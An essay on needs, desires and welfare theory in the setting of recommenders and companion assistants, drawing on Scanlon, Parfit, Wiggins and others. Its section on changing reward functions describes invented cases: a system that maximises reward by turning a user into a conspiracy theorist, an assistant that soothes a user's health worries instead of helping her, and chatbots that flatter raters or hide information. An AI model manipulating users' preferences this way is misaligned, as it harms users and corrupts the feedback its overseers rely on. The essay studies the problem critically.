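# Needs and desires when AI systems shape preferences

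## What needs, desires and preferences are, and what a needs baseline is for

A needs baseline is a minimum level of welfare at which people have the things they cannot do without. The idea is that no one should fall below it or push anyone else below it. Philosophers and policymakers use it as one of several standards for deciding who is badly off. The main alternative counts people as badly off when they do not get what they want. The two standards often give the same answer, since hungry people generally want food. They differ when people want things they could do without, or do not want things they need.

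People's desires may differ from their needs more often now that software helps to form what they want. A recommender, such as the program that orders the videos in a social media feed, predicts how a user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly. An assistant is a conversational AI system that advises people, performs tasks for them or keeps them company. Both respond to what people seem to want and may also change it.

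### Desires and preferences

A desire is a state of wanting something, and people can want almost anything. In *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined someone with desires about the chemical composition of a distant star and about whether blue was Napoleon's favourite colour. If the star turns out to contain the right elements, this person's desire is satisfied, but it would be odd to say that their life has gone better. Scanlon makes an exception for an astronomer whose life's work depends on the answer. So getting what one wants is not obviously the same as doing well.

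A preference is a ranking of one option above another. People show preferences in what they choose, state them in words, or endorse them on reflection, and these can conflict. A man who watches short videos until one in the morning has a chosen preference for videos over sleep, but he may state the opposite if a researcher asks him. His endorsed preference is the one he would approve of after informed thought. It could be either, since those late hours may be the only ones he has to himself. Philosophers who tie welfare to desires often appeal to something close to endorsed preferences. They call these informed desires, which Scanlon describes as resting on a full understanding of their objects and no errors of reasoning. A log of clicks and viewing time records only chosen preferences.

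### Needs and instrumental needs

Here, a need is something a person must have to avoid harm, whether or not they want it. This definition follows the philosopher David Wiggins. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely. They say that a Ferrari needs new leather seats, or that Mary needs a hat, and a listener can fairly ask what Mary needs it for.

The answer to that question often decides whether the need matters to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of an arsonist who needs a match to start a fire. He does need it, but nobody has any reason to give him one. His need is instrumental because he requires the match for a goal he happens to have, and he would no longer need it if he gave up that goal. Harry Frankfurt classed a sick person's need for medicine among the needs that are entirely independent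 of desire. The patient may hate the taste, believe he is well, or never have heard of the drug, but he will still suffer harm without it.

Needs of this second sort are unusual because they seem both to be matters of fact and to give other people reasons to act. That John has a migraine and needs a painkiller looks like a plain fact, but it also seems to give anyone with a painkiller a reason to offer him one. The reason holds only while the need is unmet. Everybody needs sleep, but that is no reason to offer a bed to someone who has just woken from a good night's rest.

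Many people want things they do not need. The reverse also happens, as with the many young children who, judging by how they eat, do not want the food they need.

### Needs and satisfiers

Needs are general, and each can be met by different particular things, which philosophers call satisfiers. Everyone needs food, but people meet that need with rice in some places and bread in others. Everyone needs shelter, which might be a brick flat, a timber house or a felt tent, depending on the climate and the available materials.

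The distinction helps answer the objection that people claim to need such different things that no common list could cover them. Members of a Bedouin tribe might name camels, pita bread and swords, while a young New Yorker might name good internet access and reliable trains. Much of this variety is in satisfiers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Inuit and people who live among disease-carrying mosquitoes take different precautions, but both need protection from the hazards around them. Similarly, one person gets recreation from music and another only from walking in the mountains. It is less clear whether every claimed need can be explained this way. Camels and trains both meet a need to get about, but it is harder to identify a shared need that swords meet.

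People can desire one satisfier of a need over another without needing that one in particular. Someone who has plenty of rice but would rather have bread has an unsatisfied desire but no unmet need. Something can also resemble a satisfier without being one, as when sweets stop a child's hunger for an hour without nourishing the child.

### Why a strong desire need not be an urgent claim

Almost any theory of right and wrong relies on a standard for comparing what different people stand to gain and lose. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, called such a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards lead to conclusions about the urgency of people's claims that few would accept. One of his examples is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

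Suppose the man asks strangers for help. He would rather have the monument than enough to eat, so on a subjective standard his request for stone should weigh at least as much with them as a request for food. Most people will think that it does not. Scanlon stipulated that both requests require the same sacrifice from the strangers, so the difference cannot be explained by how much they must give up. He also allowed that the man may have some claim to help because the project matters so much to him. Scanlon maintained only that this claim is weaker than a claim to food, even if the man gives the two equal weight.

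The man may still be right to build his monument. The example concerns what strangers owe him, and in his 1996 lecture Scanlon argued that people generally settle that question with different measures from those they would use to judge their own lives. He cited John Rawls's primary goods (income and wealth, powers and liberties, the social bases of self-respect) and Amartya Sen's capabilities (what a person is able to do and be, such as staying healthy and taking part in social life). Two people could score the same on either measure while one of them led a much happier and more successful life. Scanlon accepted this because the measures cover only the part of a life that social institutions have a responsibility to provide for, and the rest depends heavily on aims that people adopt for themselves.

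A needs baseline is a measure of this limited kind, which is the main reason for wanting one. Under such a baseline, people don't gain a larger claim on others by acquiring an expensive taste, and they still have a claim to a decent diet even if they have given up hoping for one. The baseline also appeals to anyone worried about recommenders, because a company that makes people want its product more has not, by that alone, made them badly off without it.

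Scanlon was less sure of the case for objective standards than his monument example suggests. He wrote that people appear to use such standards, but that the reasons why they should do so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The example illustrates some of the difficulty. It doesn't explain why an objective standard is the right one, and a reader who agrees that food is more urgent is already applying that standard.

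James Griffin described a case in which a want seems to matter more than a need. A group of scholars would rather have an extension to their library than exercise equipment for their health. Only the equipment meets a need, but Griffin argued that it would be odd if others were obliged to provide it rather than the extension, which the scholars value more. But the scholars are presumably not starving or ill, and if they are already above the minimum, a defender of a needs baseline can accept giving them the extension. Griffin's case counts against the stronger view that needs always outrank wants, which a baseline does not require.

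Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, raises a different objection, this one from welfare policy. He argues that a cash transfer is income that belongs to the recipient, just as a paycheck does, rather than aid, so nobody gains a special say over how the recipient spends it. On his view, if religious monuments are a waste of money, the state should ban them for rich and poor alike. This is a good argument against handing out food parcels for fear that people would spend cash on monuments. It is a weaker objection to Scanlon's comparison, which concerned the weight of two claims, because a society can set the size of a payment by what people need and then let them spend it as they please.

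### Systems that learn from what they affect

Nothing in the story suggests that anyone planted the man's wish for a monument. It is harder to assume that recommenders and assistants have played no part in what their users want, because these systems learn from behaviour that they also affect. A recommender ranks items in a feed, the user clicks on some of them, and those clicks become data for the next ranking. But the user could only click on what the system displayed, and weeks of such displays may have altered the user's taste. Modellers call this a closed loop. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reviews research which found that a rating displayed by the system can influence the rating a consumer then gives. It also reviews modelling work in which a recommender made opinions more extreme and the more extreme opinions raised engagement,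 closing the loop, though this result comes from equations and was not observed in people using an app. An assistant can form a similar loop with its users if its developer trains it on their ratings. The developer adjusts the model to produce more of what users rated highly, and the same users may come to like whatever the adjusted model accustoms them to. Preference shaping is a lasting change in what a person wants, caused by a system's outputs, whether or not anyone intended it.

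### Ana and the companion assistant

Ana, an invented user, has moved to a city where she knows almost nobody. Most evenings she talks to an assistant that its developer built to keep people company. Her need is companionship. Among the accounts of need that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares, David Braybrooke's list of what people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers includes companionship, and Len Doyal and Ian Gough's list includes significant primary relationships. Friends are satisfiers of Ana's need. The assistant may be one too, and whether it is matters a good deal. Her desire is for tonight's session with the assistant.

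If Ana's phone battery is flat, she has an instrumental need for a charger, which disappears if she decides to go to bed instead of using the phone. If a colleague invites her to dinner and she stays in to talk to the AI assistant, she has shown a chosen preference. She might tell her sister the next day that she would rather have gone, and we don't know which of the two she would endorse on reflection. If the assistant is unavailable one night, she does not get what she wants. She also goes without something she needs if her sessions with it were giving her companionship, but not if they were giving her only something that felt like it for an hour.

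This does not mean the developer must find Ana friends. Philosophers disagree about whether strangers owe each other company. On one view, only extreme need, where life or serious bodily harm is at stake, creates duties between strangers, and meeting the need for love or moral support is up to people who already have some connection with the person. Kimberley Brownlee argues instead that people have a general duty to associate with socially deprived people when no one else has a special responsibility for them. The other half of a needs baseline is that no one should push anyone below it, and this applies to the developer more directly. If Ana's evenings with the assistant lead her to turn down dinners until the invitations stop, she could end up with less company than when she started using it, even though she got every session she asked for.

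The developer, meanwhile, sees sessions and ratings. These could look the same whether Ana's sessions grew from twenty minutes to two hours because she became lonelier, because she found something that helps, or because training made the assistant good at keeping her talking.

How much a needs baseline can help someone in Ana's position depends on three questions. The first is whether "need" means something other than "want". If calling companionship a need only means that people want it badly, or have come to expect it, then the baseline will move whenever their wants and expectations do. The second is whether a system can change what people need. Ana might come to rely on the assistant so heavily that losing it would harm her, and then something she had only wanted would fit the definition of a need. The third is whether anyone can tell needs from desires when a system has shaped the evidence,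 including Ana's own account of how she is doing.

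## Why welfare theories built on preferences struggle when preferences change

Many economists would say that the developer of Ana's assistant doesn't have to work out what she needs. People usually know their own lives better than a company does, so a product that gives them more of what they prefer makes them better off, and nobody has to draw up a list of what is good for everyone. But this assumes that the company can consult Ana's preferences without changing them. After months of evenings with the assistant, her preferences may have changed, and someone then has to decide whether to go by the old ones or the new ones.

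### What the theories hold fixed

Revealed-preference welfare economics comes closest to how a recommender works. Economists infer a ranking of options from people's choices and count a change as an improvement if it moves people up that ranking. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes satisfied preferences as this tradition's proxy for welfare. Critics have long doubted the proxy because people can want something based on false information.

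A change of taste causes a different problem, even if everyone is well informed. Suppose a man picks documentaries over prank videos in January and does the reverse in June. A feed full of pranks makes him worse off by his January ranking and better off by his June ranking. Watching him make more choices won't show whether the feed makes him better off, because the method can compare two situations only if the same ranking applies to both.

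Philosophers who equate welfare with satisfied desire rely less on people's choices. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) divided theories of self-interest into three kinds. Hedonistic theories measure welfare by happiness, and desire-fulfilment theories measure it by how well a person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A desire-fulfilment theory can allow that a woman wants different things at twenty and at sixty, but it needs a fixed rule for deciding which of her desires count and how much.

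Parfit showed how easily such a rule can go wrong. He imagined choosing between a party and an evening at home reading *King Lear*. If he stays home and never regrets it, that doesn't show he chose the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret were enough, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit's remedy was to compare the strength of the preferences he would have in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, then staying home was better for him. The same caution applies to a user who says she is glad she downloaded an app, since she might have been just as glad of whatever she would have done instead.

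### Tastes that never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes rather than changes in taste. They did not claim that anyone could prove this assumption directly, but thought economists should adopt it if it explained more than the alternative, which was to stop asking questions as soon as tastes seemed to differ.

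Stigler and Becker redescribed what people want. In their account, households want what the two called commodities, which households produce by combining market goods with time and skill. They don't want the market goods for their own sake. A music lover, for example, wants music appreciation, and produces it from listening time and a trained ear. Each hour of listening also trains his ear a little, so he gets more appreciation from the next hour. He consumes more appreciation because it now takes less listening time to produce, while his taste for it stays the same.

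Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces how much euphoria later doses will produce. The same euphoria then takes more heroin and costs more, so he gets less of it. But if his demand for euphoria falls only slightly as the cost rises, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker treated advertising in a similar way. They were arguing against John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that advertising's central function was to create new desires. Suppose people buy rings for prestige. In Stigler and Becker's model, prestige is g times x, where x is the number of rings and g is how much prestige the buyer believes each ring provides. If a ring costs p, a unit of prestige costs p divided by g. Advertising raises g, so prestige seems cheaper and the buyer wants more rings, though he cares about prestige exactly as much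 as before. Becker later took another approach with Kevin Murphy. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, they analysed advertisements as complements, goods that people value more in combination with others.

Someone who watches more recommended chess videos every month may be like the music lover, finding each video more rewarding as his understanding grows. Or he may be like the heroin user, needing more videos for less enjoyment. As with Ana's lengthening sessions, his viewing time alone doesn't show which.

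But the approach is incomplete as a theory of welfare. Stigler and Becker concluded that a person who accurately foresees heroin's effects and takes it anyway is better off than if someone had stopped him. Few people could foresee that accurately how a year of using a frequently updated app would affect them. In their advertising model, Stigler and Becker allowed that the buyer's belief about the ring may be false, in which case he spends more money and gets no more prestige. Stable tastes explain why he bought the ring but do not show that it did him any good. We may also learn little about people from the assumption of stable tastes, because an economist can nearly always find some skill or belief to explain an apparent change of taste.

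Designers of recommenders often rely on something like this economics to justify their systems as well as to predict behaviour. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field usually describes recommenders as estimating users' preferences and using the estimates to find items that are good for them. They find this claim about welfare badly underdeveloped. They say that most research on recommenders has no explicit and coherent theory of which preferences matter for welfare, or of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers instead allude to older economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined. This criticism means that a company can't show its recommender makes people better off just by pointing to accurate predictions of what users will click, though it doesn't establish that recommenders make people worse off.

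### Parfit's drug case

Parfit devised an example in which satisfying more desires seems to do a person no good. He tells you that he is about to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour. Parfit will give you all the drug you need for the rest of your life, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

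Most people would turn this down, and if Parfit injected them anyway, they would probably go on regretting it. But the regret could be fairly mild, since the only drawbacks are the thought of being addicted and the bother of carrying supplies. The craving each morning is much stronger. A theory that Parfit called summative gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each unsatisfied desire a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. Suppose satisfying the craving counts for 50 each morning and the unsatisfied wish to be free of the drug counts for minus 5. Every day of addiction then adds 45 to the total, so the theory implies that Parfit has made the person much better off.

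One way to avoid this result is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit pointed out that this goes wrong for pain. Someone in agony strongly desires that it end, and he would also prefer not to have that desire, since he wouldn't have it if he weren't in agony. If unwanted desires don't count, neither does his desire to escape the pain, and the theory can no longer explain why the pain is bad for him.

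Parfit preferred to count only what he called global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference not to become an addict is global, and so is your preference to stop once you are one. The craving on a particular morning is local, and Parfit left it out because you have already taken such cravings into account in forming your view of the addiction. By this standard, the drug makes your life worse. Similarly, Ana might badly want each evening's session with the assistant but prefer not to be someone who depends on it. A summative theory counts every session in the developer's favour, while a global theory counts only her preference about the whole arrangement.

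In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood defends adding up satisfied desires. He doubts that anyone could want an injection so strongly, know they were getting it, keep wanting it and yet feel no pleasure. Parfit held that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, which seems to make each injection pleasant. If so, the drug is not so different from a harmless food that a friend introduces you to and that you then crave and enjoy every day. People don't usually think that a love of morning coffee ruins a life. Heathwood also compares the regret to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, but someone who can't may still do better to have the pleasures and put up with their own mild disapproval.

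This reply is persuasive about a drug that people enjoy, but less so about wanting something without enjoying it, which is what Parfit stipulated and what some people report about reaching for their phones. Heathwood says he links desire to pleasure in only one sense of the word "desire", so there may be another sense in which a person can want an injection without enjoying it. His point about the meaning of "global" is more damaging. This morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole. If that makes the craving for it a global preference, Parfit's theory has to count the cravings too.

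Even if someone could define global preferences properly, the drug case is unusually easy for a theory based on them, because the addict never comes to approve of being an addict. His view of his life as a whole stays the same, so it can be used to judge his daily cravings. Heathwood discusses another case, the Brand-New Life, in which that view changes too. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you don't like, among people you don't want to know, to do a job that doesn't interest you. You can never go back to your family or friends. But you will take a pill that gradually makes you want all of this, and you will end up with far more of your desires satisfied than if you had stayed.

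Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he wouldn't choose it himself and doesn't think turning it down is irrational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay about a similar pill, defends the opposite view, that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments they have now. That is probably closer to what most people feel, but the feeling is hard to turn into a rule. If only your present desires count, as Heathwood notes, an unfamiliar cuisine that you would love is worse for you than the dull meals you are used to, because you don't yet want it. And if you take the pill, the new desires become your present ones, so the rule then favours the new life.

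### Sour grapes

The drug and the pill raise the score by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy. Losing desires that are hard to satisfy also raises it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust their preferences to what is available, for example by no longer wanting what they cannot have. The fox has no unsatisfied desire for grapes, but that is because he can't reach any. Elster asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should decide what is just if the options open to them had already shaped those wants.

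Ana could end up like the fox. Her colleagues stop inviting her to dinner, and after some months she stops wanting to be invited. She now has fewer unsatisfied desires than when she moved to the city. A theory that measures welfare by satisfied desires implies that she is better off, and a developer who asks her how satisfied she is will conclude the same.

But adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. A runner who injures her knee, takes up swimming and comes to love it has also stopped wanting something she can't have, and hardly anyone would say she is deceiving herself. Elster distinguished adaptive preference formation, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. This distinction helps with some cases, but the runner may never have decided to stop missing her races. To explain why her change is welcome and Ana's is worrying,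 we need to know more than their preferences. We need to know either how those preferences came about or what each woman has left.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Computer scientists face the same problem when they specify what a system should maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is truly satisfied and pleased with the assistant's influence, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Parfit's remedy for the drug case doesn't help here, because her view of her life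 as a whole has changed along with her appetite.

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. This definition of "best" works as long as there is only one reward function.

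Carroll and colleagues extend this model to include changes in the person and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. To the states and actions, it adds a set of cognitive states, each written θ, which include anything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule now gives both the next state of the world and the next θ, so the system's actions can change the person who evaluates them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the system could bring about.

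In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives a score of -100 to each step in which the system shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to each step in which it doesn't. Conspiracist Bob's scores are 100 and -100 respectively. Each Bob applies his scores to every step, including those in which he would have become the other Bob. Natural Bob therefore wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, conspiracist Bob wants it always to show them, and no policy is best for both.

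Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's reaction at the time, roughly as a recommender does if its developers train it to maximise clicks over a long session. The first showing scores −100, because natural Bob hates it, and each later showing scores 100. After two steps the system's total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. After three steps it is 100, compared with 30, and the gap grows with each further step. The system needn't be hostile to Bob to convert him, because converting him produces the higher total.

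One might object that Bob's preferences haven't changed, because he always wanted to know the truth and now has false beliefs about where to find it. Stigler and Becker would presumably say this. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief probably shouldn't count as a change of preference, and they mention scoring outcomes by what Bob would think if his beliefs were correct. But existing methods for learning what people want don't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so fully. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are correct.

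### Eight rules for choosing a judge

A designer could change the system's behaviour by changing which Bob does the scoring. This table shows what happens over three steps, starting from natural Bob, under four of the rules Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Who scores the steps | Always influence | Do nothing | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 | Influence |
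| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 | Influence |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Bob must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Natural Bob objects | Allowed | Do nothing |

Following Bob's initial preferences seems to work well here, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would show him conspiracies forever, and would convert him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They adapt an example from Parfit to show that the rule can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, whatever he comes to think of it.

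Final reward gives a system even more freedom than real-time reward, because natural Bob's objections no longer reduce its reward. Converting him becomes worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the common practice of training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading the answers. A chatbot can earn a good rating by being helpful, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information that would have changed their mind.

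Under unambiguous desirability, a policy is acceptable only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as having no system. The chosen policy must also be one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome. But when the versions disagree as sharply as the two Bobs do, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

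The other four rules have similar faults. One scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the system had never acted. This avoids lock-in, but it doesn't help people improve on the course they were already taking, and it would still push Derek into poetry. A stricter rule forbids any policy that changes how the person's preferences develop, which in most of the examples leaves only inaction. A third makes the system look just one step ahead, so that it can't plan to change anyone. But the reward from clickbait comes at once and the user's loss of trust comes later, so a short-sighted system would choose clickbait where a far-sighted one would avoid it. The last rule picks out one set of preferences as the correct one. That can work if the choice is right, but the designer has to make it, and a system that serves the chosen preferences may still lead the person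 away from them, as it would with Derek.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a few small invented cases in which they chose the numbers and assumed that the designer knew everyone's preferences exactly. These cases show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. The assumption of perfect knowledge does strengthen part of the argument, because it means better data about users would not by itself remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

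### Adding up a person's selves

Defenders of preference theories can reply that a changing person is no harder to deal with than a group of people who disagree. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes this approach, proposing that a person should make decisions using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. This is more flexible than relying on the values of a single self, because a young woman can give some weight to what she will value in retirement without letting it determine the whole decision.

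Bob's case shows that averaging moves the difficulty to the choice of weights. Suppose Bob scores all three steps at each step. If the system influences him throughout, natural Bob at the first step gives that policy minus 300, and conspiracist Bob gives it 300 at each of the other two. With equal weights, the average is 100. If the system does nothing, Bob stays natural and gives that policy 30 at every step. Averaging therefore favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist unless the original Bob gets more than 45 per cent of the weight, even though the system has, in effect, created two of the three selves being averaged. Someone who follows Pettigrew can give less weight to selves that a company produced for its own benefit, and that seems reasonable. But the reason for doing so is a judgement about the influence, which doesn't come from averaging.

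The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker instead used adaptive preferences to rescue welfare economics. He considered people whose tastes lean towards whatever they currently have. If such a person would prefer a new situation to her present one, she will still prefer it after she has moved and got used to it. He showed that, under this condition, a series of changes that each look like an improvement at the time can never lead back to where it began, so an economist can speak of progress even though tastes are changing. Derek doesn't meet the condition, since he wants to be a poet only until he is one, and he could go back and forth for ever.

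Bob does meet it, but that doesn't help him much. Natural Bob and conspiracist Bob each prefer their present state, so neither would count a move to the other state as an improvement. The theory therefore gives no reason to convert natural Bob, but it also gives no reason to bring him back once someone has converted him. It offers little protection against gradual change either. If a feed showed Bob something slightly stranger each week, and he preferred each new video by the time it arrived, the whole change could count as a series of improvements.

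A preference theory can aggregate over a person's changing selves, and for ordinary changes such as growing older the results may be sensible. It has more trouble when one party to an arrangement can produce the selves that will approve of it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second example that has the same structure and numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised she wants them even for the times when she is tired and would object. Many people will feel that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the feed should leave Bob alone, but any formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

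A defender of preferences could say that the scores leave out too much, because Bob and Diana also have preferences about how others may influence them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't express these preferences directly. Adding them would probably help distinguish some cases, but a system could change them too. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may be grateful to whoever convinced him.

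Something other than their preferences therefore has to explain the difference between Bob and Diana. The explanation might be that Bob's new outlook rests on falsehoods, that Diana would approve of the nudges if she thought about them calmly, or that the two changed in different ways. It might also be that exercise protects Diana's health, which she needs whether or not she feels like getting up. But if Diana is already fit and doesn't need a workout tonight, the nudge may still seem acceptable, and a needs baseline would not explain why.

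## The case that needs do not depend on desires

If the trainer's nudges work, Diana may come to love exercise, but she will need the same amount to stay healthy. Philosophers who defend a needs baseline think something similar is true of needs in general, and that a system that changes what people want does not by itself change what they need. The best-known argument for this view is in David Wiggins's essay *Claims of Need*.

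### Needing is not an attitude

What a person needs depends on how the world is, but wanting is an attitude, so it depends on how he thinks of the thing he wants. Suppose a man with a chest infection wants a tablet because he believes it is an antibiotic. If the tablet is only sugar, he still wants it, but he doesn't need it. Julio Boltvinik's encyclopedia entry *Needs* quotes Wiggins's general version of the point. Someone who wants a thing because of some property must believe or suspect that the thing has that property, but he can need it for that reason only if it really does, whatever he believes.

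Wiggins allowed that what a person needs may depend partly on how their mind works. A patient who is terrified of needles may need a sedative before a procedure that other people can sit through without one. His need depends on his psychology but not on his wanting a sedative, and he would need one even if he had never heard of sedatives.

Stephen McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, goes further and argues that people cannot even feel their needs. Several philosophers have written that one can feel a need for food or warmth much as one can feel a desire, but McLeod found no argument for this in their work. Trees need light and water without feeling or wanting anything. He compares the needs of creatures that do have feelings to diseases, which cause symptoms but are not the symptoms themselves. In one of his examples, Al feels thirsty on a long country walk and says that he needs a drink.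 Al is probably right, but he could feel just as thirsty because of a medicine, or he could have a stomach injury and have to get water some way other than drinking.

On this view, Ana's loneliness is a symptom. If it lifts after an evening with the assistant, that is some evidence that the session gave her what she needed. But a symptom can ease while its cause remains, as when a painkiller relieves the ache of an infected tooth. McLeod thinks people learn about their own needs by inference and from what others tell them, much as a doctor learns what is wrong with a patient. So Ana could describe her feelings accurately and still be mistaken about her needs.

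The example of the trees shows that something can have needs without desires, but not that every human need resembles a tree's need for water. McLeod himself distinguishes vital needs, which people have as living organisms, from agency needs, which they must meet to deliberate, choose and form their own ideas of what is good. Companionship is hard to classify. Perhaps being alone is bad for Ana only because she minds it, in which case the harm would disappear if she stopped minding. A philosopher who says she needs company whether or not she minds being alone has to explain what harm she would still suffer if she didn't mind.

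### Wiggins's definition

Instrumental needs do depend on what someone is trying to achieve. In *The Philosophy of Need*, E. P. Brandon gives the example of Mary, who needs $200 to buy a dress. She doesn't need the dress, so there is a sense in which she doesn't need the $200 either. Wiggins called this second sense absolute. He thought that when people use "need" this way, its meaning includes the purpose of avoiding harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says a baby needs its diaper changed, where it would be bizarre to ask what for. Brian Barry objected that even then all the moral weight comes from the end, such as the baby's health, not the need.

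Some evidence suggests that ordinary speakers don't use the word "need" as Wiggins thought. In a 2023 study, *Broad, subjective, relative*, participants disagreed about whether a basic need must be something people require to avoid harm. They were more inclined to connect basic needs with flourishing, and they strongly denied that such needs must be objective or the same for everyone. Some of them may have been thinking of satisfiers, such as sushi, when the question was about needs, such as food. But the study makes it risky to rest the case on what the word means, and the case doesn't have to rest there. In *Absolute Biological Needs*, McLeod (2014) argues that some needs are independent of anyone's goals, while staying neutral on whether "need" has two senses.

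Wiggins defined an absolute need by comparing possible futures. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) reconstructs the definition in detail, roughly as follows. The relevant futures are consistent with the past and the laws of nature, realistic given the present state of technology, the economy and politics, and free of morally unacceptable acts. In at least one of them, the person must be unharmed at some later time. If she has x in every relevant future where she is unharmed at that time, she needs x.

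If S is the set of realistic and acceptable futures, then a person needs to have x at time t₁ when, for some time t₂:

*every future in S in which she is unharmed at t₂ is a future in which she has x at t₁.*

The two times can differ. A traveller may need a vaccination in March to be unharmed in June.

The restriction to acceptable futures explains why a barefoot man needs money for shoes. He could avoid harm without money by stealing a pair, but the definition excludes futures in which he steals. The restriction to realistic futures explains why a diabetic needs insulin even though someone could, in principle, discover a cure tonight. Wiggins set such strict limits because he was mostly interested in needs that could support a political claim, and a state can't provide what nobody knows how to make. Colton points out that one can relax these limits for other purposes, so that a man trapped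 in a cave may need a miracle.

None of these steps involves what the person wants. If training makes the assistant better at keeping Ana talking, she may start to prefer futures with longer sessions, but this doesn't by itself change which futures leave her unharmed. She doesn't need tonight's session, because there is almost certainly a realistic future in which she phones her sister or goes to bed early instead and is unharmed. She does need companionship if she has had some company in every realistic future in which she is unharmed a year from now. Whether that is true depends on what isolation does to people, so asking Ana how much she enjoys her evenings won't settle it.

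### Grading needs

Needing insulin is more serious than needing a haircut before a job interview. Wiggins had several terms for such differences. A need's badness is how grave the harm will be if the need goes unmet, and its urgency is how soon someone must act to prevent that harm. A need is entrenched if no realistic change to the person's life would free her from it. It is substitutable to the extent that something else would do instead. It is basic if it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or a fact about how human beings are made.

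Substitutability was important in the dispute that led Wiggins to write about needs. According to Brandon, Wiggins had seen how cost-benefit analysis affected the planning of motorways around London in the late 1960s, and he thought the planners were sacrificing some people's vital interests for a less important benefit to many others. One argument for motorways was that people needed mobility to reach supermarkets and similar places. Wiggins replied that people's lasting need is for access to the places they use often. Planners could also provide that access by putting those places nearer to people's homes, so people needed the motorway only as long as the places stayed where they were.

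The table below applies Wiggins's terms to four things a person might say she needs. The entries are rough, and several are debatable.

| | Badness | Urgency | Entrenchment | Substitutability | Basic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, for someone with type 1 diabetes | Death | Hours or days | High, until there is a practical cure | Almost none | Yes, because of how this person's body works |
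| Sleep | Serious if the loss continues | Rises over a night or two | Complete | Almost none, though a nap can replace part of a night | Yes |
| Companionship | Possibly serious after months or years | Low on most single evenings | High for most people | Little for company itself, but many different people can provide it | Probably |
| A video feed | Usually slight | Low | Low, since most people could give it up | High: a book, music or a walk | No |

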